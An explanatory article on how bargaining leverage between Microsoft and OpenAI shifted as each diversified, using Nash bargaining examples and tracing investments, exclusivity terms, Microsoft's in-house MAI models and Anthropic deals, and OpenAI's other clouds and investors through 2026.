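# Bargaining leverage between Microsoft and OpenAI after both diversified

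## What is bargaining leverage, and what did Microsoft and OpenAI first need from each other?

Microsoft is an American software company that also runs Azure, one of the world's largest cloud computing businesses. OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit artificial intelligence research laboratory and develops ChatGPT and the GPT models. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. By early 2023 it was OpenAI's largest investor, its only cloud provider and the exclusive licensee of most of its technology. The companies later loosened these ties gradually, and in April 2026 they ended the exclusive terms, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026) reported.

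While the exclusive terms lasted, either company could have hurt the other badly by ending the partnership. OpenAI had nowhere else to run its models, and Microsoft was building products on models it had not developed. How much one company can demand of another in that position depends largely on what each would lose if they parted.

### Leverage, outside options and the surplus

Bargaining leverage is the ability to get a concession because refusing would hurt the other side more than granting it. A landlord who wants another $50 a month will probably get it if moving would cost the tenant $2,000, but probably not if an equally good flat next door is available at the old rent.

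The flat next door is the tenant's outside option, which is what a party would have if the relationship broke down. The surplus is the value the two sides create together beyond the sum of their outside options. A tenant who joins the waiting list for other flats without giving notice on the current one is hedging, which means improving an outside option while staying in the relationship.

The mathematician John Nash worked out the standard rule for dividing a surplus in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). He set a few conditions for a reasonable bargain, such as that the parties divide the whole surplus and that parties in identical positions get equal shares. The only division that meets them all maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, where a side's gain is what it gets above its fallback. If the fallback is the outside option and the parties are simply dividing money, each side gets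 its outside option plus half the surplus.

Suppose Microsoft and OpenAI together produce a value of 100, and if they split up, Microsoft would have 20 and OpenAI 10. These numbers are invented for illustration and are not estimates about the real companies. The surplus from staying together is 100 − 20 − 10 = 70. Each company gets half of that, 35, on top of what it would have alone, so Microsoft gets 55 and OpenAI gets 45. (The product of their gains is 35 × 35 = 1,225, compared with 40 × 30 = 1,200 for a split of 60 to 40.) Now suppose OpenAI hedges, and then Microsoft does too.

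| | Microsoft's outside option | OpenAI's outside option | Surplus | Microsoft gets | OpenAI gets | Each side's loss from a break |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20 | 10 | 70 | 55 | 45 | 35 |
| OpenAI hedges | 20 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| Microsoft hedges too | 30 | 40 | 30 | 45 | 55 | 15 |

OpenAI's better alternatives cost Microsoft 15, even though Microsoft's own position hasn't changed. Microsoft then wins back 5 by hedging too. The total stays at 100, so the hedging only moves money from one side to the other, and in practice it would also cost money.

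The last column matters at least as much as the split. Each side would have lost 35 from a break at the start, but would lose only 15 at the end. A threat to leave is therefore less damaging to the company that receives it, but easier to believe, because the company making it would also lose less by carrying it out.

The model leaves out a lot. It assumes equal bargaining skill, which is why each side gets half the surplus. If Microsoft's negotiators could reliably take 60% of the surplus, Microsoft would start with 62 instead of 55. The model also assumes that the parties are dividing a single good that can be split in any proportion, like money. A board seat or an exclusive licence can't be split that way, although a company can sometimes pay cash for one.

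*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) shows that when two parties take turns making offers, the effect of an outside option depends on why they settle. If they settle because they fear the talks may collapse, outside options shift the split as they do in the table. But if they settle because delay hurts them, the split depends on each side's income during the dispute, and an outside option only sets a minimum for the side that has it. In the second case, if neither company earns anything during the dispute and both are equally patient, they split the 100 evenly. Raising OpenAI's outside option from 10 to 40 then changes nothing, because OpenAI was already getting 50. Raising it to 60 would get OpenAI exactly 60, whereas the Nash rule, with Microsoft's option still at 20, would give it 70.

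Which version fits these two companies probably depends on what would happen if talks failed. Their 2023 contract had a term of about eight years, according to *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a decision by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) on whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI. When the companies negotiated changes to that contract, failure would ordinarily have left the old terms in place, which looks more like the floor version. In a crisis that could have ended the partnership, the table is the better guide.

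### What each side lacked

OpenAI initially had alternatives to Microsoft. GeekWire, a technology news site, reviewed more than 200 documents from the lawsuit in which Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, accused the company of abandoning its nonprofit mission. Musk's side picked the exhibits, so the record is partial, but it includes emails Microsoft executives wrote at the time. In 2016 OpenAI was running its research on Amazon's cloud, under a deal that gave it $50 million of computing for $10 million. Sam Altman, who later became its chief executive, then negotiated $50 million of donated computing from Microsoft over three years. A year later OpenAI wanted far more computing to train a system to play the video game Dota 2. A Microsoft cloud executive called the cost a non-starter, and OpenAI took the project to Google.

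By January 2018 Microsoft's leaders doubted that the relationship was worth much. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", the chips used to train AI models. A supplier has no leverage if any other supplier would do. Scott expected the harm from a break to be mostly bad publicity, with OpenAI moving to Amazon and disparaging Azure as it left.

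Eighteen months later both sides had more at stake. OpenAI's research had become very expensive, and Microsoft could supply the money and computers it needed. In its announcement of the deal, OpenAI (2019) explained that increasingly powerful systems required a lot of capital for computing, and that building a product to pay for it would mean changing focus. It planned to license some of its technology instead, with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling it.

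Microsoft lacked a leading model. In 2019 Scott emailed Satya Nadella, the chief executive, and Bill Gates, the co-founder, under the subject line "thoughts on OpenAI". Confino (2024), writing in Fortune, says the email ultimately set off Microsoft's AI investment. Scott had looked into the gap between Google and Microsoft in training models and had become "very, very worried". Nadella forwarded the email to Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, to explain why he wanted the deal.

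Microsoft's outside option in 2019 was to develop models in-house, starting well behind Google. Gates wanted the company to build its own AI, according to Nadella's deposition, but Nadella and Scott judged OpenAI's work on large language models more promising than the other approaches of the time.

OpenAI's outside option is harder to establish. GeekWire reported that Nadella testified in the Musk case in May 2026 that OpenAI had been a fledgling lab no one else was willing to fund. Microsoft was a defendant, so this account suited its interests. Amazon and Google had both been willing to sell OpenAI computing, but the released documents do not show a rival offer to invest $1 billion.

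### The exclusive terms

The 2019 agreement addressed both companies' needs. OpenAI would move its services to Azure, and the companies would jointly build new supercomputing technology there, according to Microsoft (2019). Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and received a commercial licence to its technology, along with an option to invest a second billion dollars. The CMA found that Microsoft alone was at first responsible for commercialising what the partnership produced.

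That division of labour soon blurred. In June 2020 OpenAI launched an API, the interface through which developers pay to use a model in their own software. Three months later the companies announced that Microsoft would license GPT-3, then OpenAI's most powerful language model. Microsoft (2020) said the licence was exclusive. OpenAI (2020) did not call it exclusive, and stressed that customers of its API would notice no change. By both accounts, OpenAI itself continued to sell access to GPT-3. Because the API ran on Azure, Microsoft also stood to earn from the computing that OpenAI's customers used.

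Documents that GeekWire reviewed suggest that OpenAI was eager for more of Microsoft's money. During talks over a new investment in February 2021, Altman told Microsoft's team that OpenAI was happy to move significantly from the term sheet and wanted to make Microsoft "a bunch of money as quickly as we can". Microsoft committed up to $2 billion that March. In 2022, people inside OpenAI cited $100 million of revenue more often than any other goal. Mira Murati, then one of its vice presidents, testified that Altman had called the target important for keeping Microsoft's investments coming. This is about as clear an example of leverage as the record offers. OpenAI had said in 2019 that it didn't want to become a product company, but three years later it was expanding its sales team because Microsoft wanted to see revenue.

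In January 2023, two months after the launch of ChatGPT, Microsoft invested another $10 billion in OpenAI. Azure would power all of OpenAI's work "across research, products and API services" (Microsoft, 2023), while each company could sell the resulting technology independently. The CMA found that the contract also required OpenAI to buy a series of supercomputers from Microsoft and host all its models and services solely on Azure, and that each company paid the other a share of what it earned from the technology.

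The three rounds total $13 billion, the figure usually quoted. Microsoft's securities filing calls this sum "total funding commitments", as quoted in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The cash paid may therefore be less than the amount promised. FTC staff also found that deals of this type between cloud companies and AI developers required the developer to spend much of the investment on the investor's own cloud. They called this circular spending and noted that it may reduce what the investor stands to lose. OpenAI capped its investors' returns, and Hood wrote to colleagues in 2019 that if OpenAI succeeded, the real money for Microsoft would come from Azure.

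Exclusivity made OpenAI's outside option worse over time, because the contract forbade a second supplier while OpenAI's need for computing kept growing. In early 2023 ChatGPT had hit its capacity limit of 6 million daily users, and Altman told Nadella that OpenAI had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up. The CMA concluded that control of computing gave Microsoft "a means to exert significant pressure on OpenAI". OpenAI at first told the CMA that Microsoft could not materially influence its policy, but in September 2024 it sent a submission about Microsoft's position in five critical inputs, with examples of how Microsoft had used them. The CMA redacted most of the details. By then OpenAI wanted looser terms and had a reason to stress its dependence, but Microsoft itself accepted that it had held material influence since 2019.

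Microsoft had also limited its own options. Nadella testified that it could not build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself, so its own AI teams went without. He called the decision a "one-way door" and said that Microsoft was taking "a massive dependency on OpenAI". In April 2022, as Microsoft prepared the $10 billion investment, he wrote in an internal email that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had brought in the young Microsoft to supply the operating system for its personal computer, and Microsoft ended up with the more valuable business.

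The licence partly protected Microsoft against that, because with rights to OpenAI's technology it would not have to start from nothing if relations soured. But the licence did not cover artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI described in 2019 as a system able to master more fields than any one human, each to the level of a world expert. Under the original terms, OpenAI's board could declare that the company had reached AGI and so cut Microsoft off from later models.

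### Influence without a shareholder's control

Microsoft could not replace OpenAI's management by electing directors, as an investor that puts in most of a company's money usually can. OpenAI had set up a profit-making subsidiary in 2019 to raise capital, but the nonprofit kept control of it. When OpenAI (2023) announced the $10 billion investment, it repeated that the nonprofit still governed the company. Microsoft's money went into the subsidiary and did not make Microsoft a member of the nonprofit. The early agreements let Microsoft appoint one director to the nonprofit's board, but it never used that right, and the 2023 agreements dropped it.

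Microsoft had an effective veto over OpenAI's "Major Decisions", such as a merger or a change to the company's structure. These decisions needed the approval of investors holding a majority of the contributed capital, according to an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, and Microsoft had contributed 85% of it. The veto gave Microsoft no say over which models OpenAI built or what research it pursued.

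Events in November 2023 showed that Microsoft could influence OpenAI despite the gap in its rights. The nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive without consulting Microsoft, which had less than an hour's notice before the public announcement. Microsoft then said it would hire Altman and any OpenAI staff who wanted to follow him. Most of the staff threatened to resign and join Microsoft, and within days the board agreed to take Altman back. The CMA judged Microsoft "an influential actor, rather than a driver", since the staff had organised their own petition, but it added that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support.

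Microsoft had given OpenAI's employees a much better outside option than they had the week before, which left the board at risk of losing nearly everything it governed. Microsoft estimated that absorbing the team would cost roughly $25 billion, almost twice what it had committed to OpenAI. Nadella said in his deposition that hiring them was not his preferred outcome, but that the worst one would have been for them to join Microsoft's competitors.

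## How did Microsoft come to treat OpenAI as a competitor and use other models?

Microsoft first named OpenAI as a competitor in late July 2024, eight months after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and took him back. The listing appeared in Microsoft's 10-K, the annual report that US public companies file with the securities regulator. Shibu notes in *OpenAI's Biggest Investor Is Now Listed as a Rival* that Microsoft had described OpenAI only as a partner in its 2023 report and had mentioned it once in its 2022 report, in connection with an Azure service.

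The models that Microsoft bought and built are better evidence of how far it could do without OpenAI than the change that made headlines.

### The competitor list of 2024

Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2024) lists OpenAI as a competitor in two places. In the section on Azure, Microsoft wrote that its AI products compete with those of Amazon, Google and "other emerging competitors, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta", and that many of these "are also current or potential partners". In the section on search and news advertising, it listed OpenAI directly after Google. Microsoft also described a long-term partnership in which it used OpenAI's models across its products and OpenAI ran all its computing on Azure.

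By then the two companies sold overlapping products. NBC New York explained that a business could buy access to OpenAI's models from OpenAI directly or through Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, and that anyone who wanted a chatbot could choose between ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. A few days before the filing, OpenAI had announced SearchGPT, a prototype search engine that would compete with Microsoft's Bing. OpenAI's spokesperson responded that the relationship had not changed and that the companies had set up the partnership on the understanding that they would compete. That fits the 2023 terms, which let each company sell the technology independently.

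Another reading is that Microsoft called OpenAI a competitor to look less entangled with it while regulators were examining their relationship. The FTC had opened an investigation into the partnership a month earlier, according to Shibu, and Britain's CMA was still deciding whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI. Microsoft had given up its non-voting seat on OpenAI's board that same July.

But the same 10-K repeated that Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, which is odd if Microsoft was trying to look more distant. The companies' products overlapped enough to justify listing OpenAI as a competitor even without regulatory scrutiny. Scrutiny may have affected the timing, but we can't tell from the filing's wording.

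### The names disappear

A year later, Microsoft had removed OpenAI from both passages. Its *Form 10-K* (2025) lists "hyperscalers" (the largest cloud companies), unnamed emerging competitors and open source offerings as rivals to its AI products, and "search engines" as rivals to its search business. Microsoft also stopped naming Amazon and Google as competitors to Azure, Slack and Zoom as competitors to Office, and Sony and Nintendo as competitors to Xbox. It cut the paragraph that had introduced OpenAI as a long-term partner. The competition passages in its *Form 10-K* (2026) are almost the same as in 2025 and again name no company. OpenAI was on the list for only one year, although people still cite the 2024 entry as if it were Microsoft's current wording.

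Removing OpenAI's name in 2025 can't mean that the two companies had stopped competing, because Microsoft still competed with Google in search and with Sony in games consoles that year. By the same reasoning, adding the name in 2024 is poor evidence of a sudden change of attitude. It does show that by July 2024 Microsoft was willing to call OpenAI a competitor in a document where a misleading statement can bring legal liability, but not when Microsoft began to think of OpenAI that way or how much of OpenAI's technology it planned to replace.

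In all three reports, Microsoft stated its belief that no single licence or outside agreement was critical to developing its products. It wrote this even in 2024, when its Copilot products ran on OpenAI's models, so this standard wording may be poor evidence of how much Microsoft relied on OpenAI.

The risk sections are more informative because Microsoft rewrote them. In 2025 it warned generally that new competitors kept entering the AI market. In 2026 it added "frontier model providers", companies that build the most capable models, and noted that some were also current or potential partners. That description covers both OpenAI and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

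Microsoft also added a warning in 2026 that its AI strategy depends partly on outside companies that supply it with models. Many of those suppliers compete with Microsoft, and some are large Azure customers. Microsoft's own AI products could become less competitive if its contracts with them or its access to their technology changed. Developing its own models could also raise costs and reduce margins. This warning describes Microsoft's position with OpenAI much more closely than the 2024 list did.

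### Hiring a team and buying from Anthropic

Microsoft had started on an alternative in March 2024, four months before the filing, when it hired Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind and later of the start-up Inflection AI. Suleyman became chief executive of a new unit called Microsoft AI, and several Inflection employees also joined, NBC New York reported. According to press reports at the time, Microsoft paid Inflection about $650 million, mostly to license its models. The payment was about 5% of the $13 billion Microsoft had committed to OpenAI. In November 2023, Microsoft had similarly offered to hire OpenAI's staff without buying the company.

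The unit's models are called MAI, for Microsoft AI. The first speech model, MAI-Voice, came out in August 2025, according to The AI Economy's *Microsoft's MAI Slate Just Became a Real Portfolio*. Until then, Microsoft had little of its own that could replace OpenAI's large language models, and buying models from a second supplier was quicker than building them.

On 24 September 2025 Microsoft announced that customers could use Anthropic's Claude models in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the paid assistant that works with Word, Excel and Outlook. They could choose Claude in Researcher, a tool for longer research tasks, and in Copilot Studio, where businesses build their own AI agents. Claude initially ran outside Microsoft's data centres, so Microsoft was paying for computing on another company's cloud. OpenAI's models remained the default and were not removed from any product, but Copilot now also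 worked with another leading model.

On 18 November 2025 Microsoft made a much larger deal with Anthropic and Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips. Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Azure, while Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion. Microsoft's cloud customers gained access to Claude through Foundry, the company's platform for building with AI models. By January 2026 Microsoft was promoting Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 side by side as Foundry products on the web page for its own AI chip, the Maia 200.

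In this deal, as in Microsoft's deals with OpenAI, Anthropic received investment and promised to spend heavily on Azure, but neither side gave up its alternatives. Amazon remained Anthropic's main cloud provider, and Anthropic went on selling Claude through Microsoft's rivals. This limits Claude's value to Microsoft as a replacement for OpenAI's models. Claude could keep Copilot working if those models became unavailable or too expensive, but customers could also get Claude from Amazon or Google. Even so, the deal meant that OpenAI could no longer assume Microsoft had nothing comparable to sell.

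### Microsoft's own models in 2026

Renegotiated terms in 2025 had freed Microsoft to build competing models, as Stan (2026), in *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps*, noted. The results reached products the following spring, beginning with images and speech. In April 2026 Redmond Channel Partner (2026) reported that Microsoft was introducing MAI-Image-2, an image generator, in Bing, PowerPoint and Copilot. Outside developers could buy it too, at $5 per million tokens of text input and $33 per million tokens of image output. (Tokens are the small pieces of text or image in which AI companies measure use.)

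Microsoft presented seven more models at its Build conference in June, including its first reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026) describes the model as having about a trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and using 35 billion of them at a time, which makes it cheaper to run.

Microsoft AI trained the model without distillation, the practice of teaching one model with the outputs of another. Distilling GPT models would probably have been faster, but each new generation might then have needed access to OpenAI's latest model. That dependence would have weakened Microsoft's outside option, because Microsoft was preparing for the possibility of losing that access and would have lost its source of improvement along with it.

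By the end of July, Microsoft had put its own models into a range of products. The table draws on Suleyman's *Optimizing the frontier performance curve* (2026) and Microsoft AI's *Hill-Climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* (2026). Microsoft made all the comparisons in the table.

| Product | Microsoft's model | Role by July 2026 | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Image Creator | MAI-Image-2.5-Flash | Default | – |
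| PowerPoint (images) | MAI-Image-2.5-Flash | In use | Chip costs up to 84% lower than with OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 |
| OneDrive (photo editing) | MAI-Image-2.5-Flash | Default for key editing tasks | Users save results 26% more often |
| Dynamics 365 Contact Center (call centres) | MAI-Voice-2-Flash | In use | Chip costs up to 89% lower |
| Dragon Copilot (medical records) | MAI-Transcribe-1.5 | In use for multilingual work | Half as many errors |
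| GitHub Copilot (programming) | MAI-Code-1-Flash | In use | Developers accept its code about 10% more often than that of GPT-5.4 Mini |
| Excel | MAI-Code-1-Flash with further training | In use for some requests | On par with GPT-5.6 for the most common tasks |
| MDASH (finding security flaws) | MAI-Cyber-1-Flash | Up to 90% of tasks | GPT-5.4 handles the hardest 10% |

Accounts of the model's role in GitHub Copilot differ slightly. The Stack, a technology news site, reported in June that Microsoft was making MAI-Code-1-Flash the default. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Code-1-Flash* describes a weaker role, in which an automatic picker may send a task to Microsoft's model but users can still choose a model themselves. Microsoft later reported that millions of developers were using it. Such a picker is useful to Microsoft in negotiations because it can move work between suppliers without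 customers having to change anything.

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic still handled most of the traffic in Copilot, Microsoft's main assistant, according to Stan, who was relaying a Bloomberg report. Microsoft was using its own models where they were cheaper or where customers' data had to stay in a particular place. Channel Insider's *Microsoft Shifts More AI Workloads to In-House MAI Models*, which summarises the same report, puts the number of Excel and Outlook prompts going to MAI models at tens of thousands a week, while Copilot processed millions. If those figures were 50,000 and 5 million, Microsoft had moved about 1% of the prompts.

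These figures date from early July and may already understate the change, because Microsoft AI wrote later that month that it was preparing similar models for Copilot Chat, Outlook and PowerPoint.

### How far Microsoft's models trail the leaders

The best-documented gap is in programming. Microsoft AI reported that MAI Thinking 1 matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests whether a model can fix problems in real software. Thurrott's *Build 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 in February, so Microsoft was about four months behind on this test. Customers waited longer, because the model was in private preview until Microsoft opened it to the public in August. In Microsoft AI's blind comparison of answers to 1,276 tasks, professional raters preferred MAI Thinking 1 to Claude Sonnet 4.6, a less demanding comparison because Sonnet is a cheaper line than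 Opus.

On 17 November 2026 Microsoft released another seven models. According to Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026), MAI Code 2 reaches 98% of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at about 40% of the price, and 96% of the quality of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 at 5% of the price. If GPT-6.1 Sol solved 80 problems out of 100, a model with 98% of its quality would solve about 78, which is a small loss for most everyday coding. But an average shows little about performance on the hardest problems, where a nearly correct solution may be useless to a customer.

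The choice of models for comparison also makes Microsoft look better. Sol is OpenAI's cheaper line, and the coding figures don't include OpenAI's stronger Astra models or Anthropic's Fable models. The figures therefore show that Microsoft is close behind good mid-priced models, but not how far it trails the best ones.

In cybersecurity, Microsoft does report beating the leaders. Suleyman wrote in July that Microsoft's MDASH system ranked first on CyberGym, a security benchmark, 12 percentage points ahead of Anthropic's Mythos and at half the cost. MDASH still relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for its hardest problems. In November, Microsoft AI reported that a newer model, MAI Cyber 2 Flash, beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a related benchmark at less than 2% of the cost per task.

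Cyber, image and speech models each do one kind of work, and Microsoft can train them on its own products' tools and data. Matching OpenAI in these areas doesn't require matching it overall. Smith (2026), in *At Ignite, Microsoft Makes the Case for “Good Enough” Coding Models*, interprets the November releases as a bet that software teams need affordable models for specific tasks more than the strongest model for every job.

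### What it would cost to do without OpenAI

If OpenAI demanded far higher prices or stopped supplying new models, Microsoft's licence would keep it from losing everything at once, but it would have to plan for products without OpenAI's next generation. Image generation in Bing, call-centre speech and medical transcription would carry on much as before. In most of these areas, Microsoft has reported better results or much lower costs with its own models, so OpenAI could gain very little by threatening to withhold OpenAI models.

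Common requests in Excel and GitHub Copilot come next. Microsoft reports similar quality there, and the Excel model runs on both older and recent Nvidia chips, which makes it easier to find capacity. But serving every such request would be a much bigger job than serving tens of thousands a week. Microsoft's GitHub comparison was with GPT-5.4 Mini, one of OpenAI's small models, so the result covers the programming work for which OpenAI's models were easiest to replace.

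The remaining work is difficult, general and expensive, so a count of tasks understates its importance. In MDASH, Microsoft's model handles 90 of every 100 tasks and OpenAI's handles 10. If, purely for illustration, a task cost 20 times as much on OpenAI's model, the 90 tasks would cost 90 units and the 10 would cost 200, giving OpenAI 69% of the spending. Customers may also judge the whole product by how it handles those 10 tasks.

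Microsoft's realistic substitute for that work is Claude, which costs more. InternetUA's *Менше витрат на ШІ. Microsoft замінює ChatGPT і Claude власними моделями* (2026), an article on a Ukrainian technology site, gives list prices from July 2026. OpenAI charged $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens for GPT-5.5, while Anthropic charged $10 and $50 for Fable 5. A request with 100,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens would cost $0.80 with GPT-5.5 and $1.50 with Fable 5. The difference for Microsoft is probably larger, because it gets a discount from OpenAI under a partnership that runs to 2032. Fable 5 may be the stronger model, in which case some of the extra money would buy better answers.

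Switching models also takes engineering work, which Microsoft has been trying to reduce in advance. Suleyman argued that every business must now assume that any model it relies on could disappear, whether through a security incident, a geopolitical shift or "a business or policy misalignment". He said every model in a product "should be substitutable", which requires that the surrounding software, including its memory and tools, not depend on one family of models. He did not single out OpenAI, but a company that has done this work can credibly threaten to leave any supplier.

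Microsoft has talked publicly about cutting back on Anthropic more than on OpenAI. Suleyman said in June 2026 that Microsoft pays Anthropic a great deal and aims to reduce that spending and eventually end it, according to *微软自研AI模型MAI开始接手Office应用 逐步替代OpenAI和Anthropic* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家 that also relays Bloomberg's reporting. The reason appears to be price, since Microsoft gets OpenAI's latest models at a discount and Anthropic's are expensive. The discount won't last forever, and the report says Suleyman's team is working to ensure that Microsoft never has to accept whatever prices the leading labs set.

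Replacing Anthropic, its most expensive supplier, first would save Microsoft money but could weaken it in talks with OpenAI. Claude is Microsoft's best substitute for OpenAI's models on difficult work that its own models can't yet do. If MAI models replaced Claude in Microsoft's products before they could match OpenAI's best, Microsoft would have a weaker alternative to OpenAI. It could still go back to Anthropic, but OpenAI would have more reason to fear a competitor that already handles part of Copilot's traffic than one Microsoft would have to bring back.

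## How did OpenAI find other clouds, investors and sales channels?

While Microsoft bought and built other models, OpenAI looked for other partners. By late 2026, it had other computing suppliers and investors, and it could sell through a large cloud besides Azure. It had also promised its suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars.

### Computing from other clouds

OpenAI's first step towards using other clouds barely reduced its dependence on Microsoft. In June 2024 Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, a database company with a smaller cloud business, announced that OpenAI would use Oracle's data centres as an extension of Azure. OpenAI got more chips, but still through Microsoft.

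In January 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate, a venture to build data centres in the United States with Oracle, the Japanese investment company SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX. The partners said they intended to invest $500 billion over four years, $100 billion of it immediately, but the plan did not oblige anyone to spend the full amount. On the same day Microsoft disclosed that it had given up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity in return for a right of first refusal. OpenAI soon signed contracts with other cloud providers.

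The table's Google entry comes from Foley (2026), *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, and the 2026 Amazon figures come from OpenAI (2026). Everything else in the table comes from company announcements and press reports of the time.

| Supplier | Date | Size | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI chips | March, May and September 2025 | Up to $22.4 billion in total | About five years for the first contract |
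| Google Cloud | Summer 2025 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Oracle, as part of Stargate | July 2025 | 4.5 gigawatts, reportedly worth about $300 billion | About five years, from 2027 |
| Amazon | November 2025 | $38 billion | Seven years |
| Amazon, expanded contract | February 2026 | A further $100 billion, including about 2 gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips | Eight years |

Gigawatts measure the power the computers draw, and a large nuclear power plant produces about one gigawatt. The announced sums for CoreWeave, Oracle and Amazon total roughly $460 billion.

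Much of this capacity did not exist when OpenAI signed for it. Oracle delivered the first Nvidia chips to a Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, in June 2025, and OpenAI was running early work there by September, but most of the Oracle contract covers 2027 and later. OpenAI was using Google's cloud for ChatGPT by July 2025. Amazon's first contract gave OpenAI immediate access to existing data centres, with the rest of the capacity due by the end of 2026. Amazon reported with its first-quarter 2026 results that OpenAI's use of the 2 gigawatts of Trainium would start ramping up in 2027.

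The delay between signing a contract and getting the computing limits OpenAI's leverage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI needs 100 units of computing and has 20 running outside Azure, with 60 more due in two years. If Microsoft cut off its access to Azure today, OpenAI would be 80 units short. In two years, with the same needs, it would be 20 short. A signed contract therefore helps OpenAI in talks about its future with Microsoft, but would help little in an immediate crisis.

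### Money from other investors

Other investors began to outweigh Microsoft in 2025. OpenAI had raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, with Microsoft among the investors, and in March 2025 it announced a round of up to $40 billion led by SoftBank. At first the SoftBank money arguably gave Microsoft more leverage, because SoftBank could reduce the total to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure as a more conventional company by the end of the year, and OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to do that. OpenAI restructured in October 2025.

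OpenAI raised three times as much in its next round, $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each, together 90% of the round. Microsoft also took part, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026).

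*Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports that investors had put more than $180 billion into OpenAI by September 2026. Microsoft's original $13 billion is about 7% of that, whereas in 2019 Microsoft had supplied 85% of the capital. Its stake is much larger because it invested when OpenAI was cheap. Neowin's *OpenAI goes multi-cloud as Microsoft agreement shifts to non-exclusive* puts the stake at 27% in October 2025, before the latest rounds. But Microsoft could no longer threaten to leave OpenAI short of money, because others were willing to supply far more than Microsoft ever had.

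Amazon would invest $15 billion in OpenAI by the end of March 2026 and another $35 billion later. According to Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information, the second payment would depend on a stock market listing or an AGI milestone.

The securities filings confirm only part of that. GeekWire's *How Amazon's $50B OpenAI deal actually works* explains that Amazon could buy the remaining shares at any time, but would have to buy them if either of two events occurred. One was a listing, and Amazon redacted the other. Altman told CNBC that OpenAI was not making new deals that stop when it reaches AGI, which fits poorly with the AGI theory but does not rule it out. Amazon's obligation would expire at the end of 2028, or earlier if the companies terminated a separate agreement to develop products together. If Microsoft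 had won a legal challenge to that agreement before Amazon paid, OpenAI might therefore have lost up to $35 billion as well as the products.

Amazon finished paying much sooner than it had to. It invested $13.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and the last $21.3 billion in July, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. Amazon gave no reason. Under the published terms, a listing can't have forced the payment, because that deadline would have come only after OpenAI made its listing documents public. Either OpenAI reached the secret milestone or Amazon chose to buy early. The exact sum in the filing suggests that the price per share was fixed in February. If so, buying early would have made sense, because by September OpenAI was seeking a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Either way, Amazon can no longer pressure OpenAI by withholding the $35 billion.

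OpenAI has not yet listed its shares. In June 2026 it confirmed that it had confidentially filed a draft prospectus with the US securities regulator. In September Altman ruled out a listing that year, telling Fortune that the timing would be ill-advised "given everything happening with safety". According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026), the Financial Times reported on 1 December that OpenAI was now aiming for the first half of 2027.

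Money was also getting harder to raise. In September, OpenAI sought $30 billion at a $1.4 trillion valuation, but investors were less interested than it expected, so it lowered the target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. By early December, it was known to have received about $11 billion. Safety may have been Altman's real reason for delaying a listing, but weak demand from private investors would also be a reason to wait. A listing would let OpenAI raise money from the general public and funds that can't buy private shares. Until then, it relies on a fairly small group of very large investors. An investor ready to put in several billion dollars, as Microsoft could, probably has more influence than it did in March.

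### Selling through Amazon

Many companies keep their records and software on Amazon's cloud, Amazon Web Services (AWS), and would rather buy AI models there too. They can keep their data inside security controls they have already approved and pay through a contract they already have. Amazon sells models through a service called Bedrock, its counterpart to Microsoft's Foundry. Until April 2026 a Bedrock customer could buy Anthropic's Claude but not OpenAI's main models. (Bedrock did offer two less capable OpenAI models that anyone could download.)

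AWS customers could buy OpenAI's models directly from OpenAI or through Azure. But a bank that kept its customer records on AWS would have had to approve another supplier, sign another contract and send sensitive data to another company's computers. If 100 such banks preferred OpenAI's models but 30 chose Claude to avoid this, OpenAI would lose 30 sales. These numbers are hypothetical, and OpenAI has not published an estimate of what it lost.

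OpenAI's revenue chief, Denise Dresser, made the same complaint in a memo to staff that leaked in April 2026. Windows Central's *The work we're doing together remains ambitious* quotes her as writing that the Microsoft partnership "has been foundational to our success" but "has also limited our ability to meet enterprises where they are". She called customer demand since the Amazon deal "frankly staggering".

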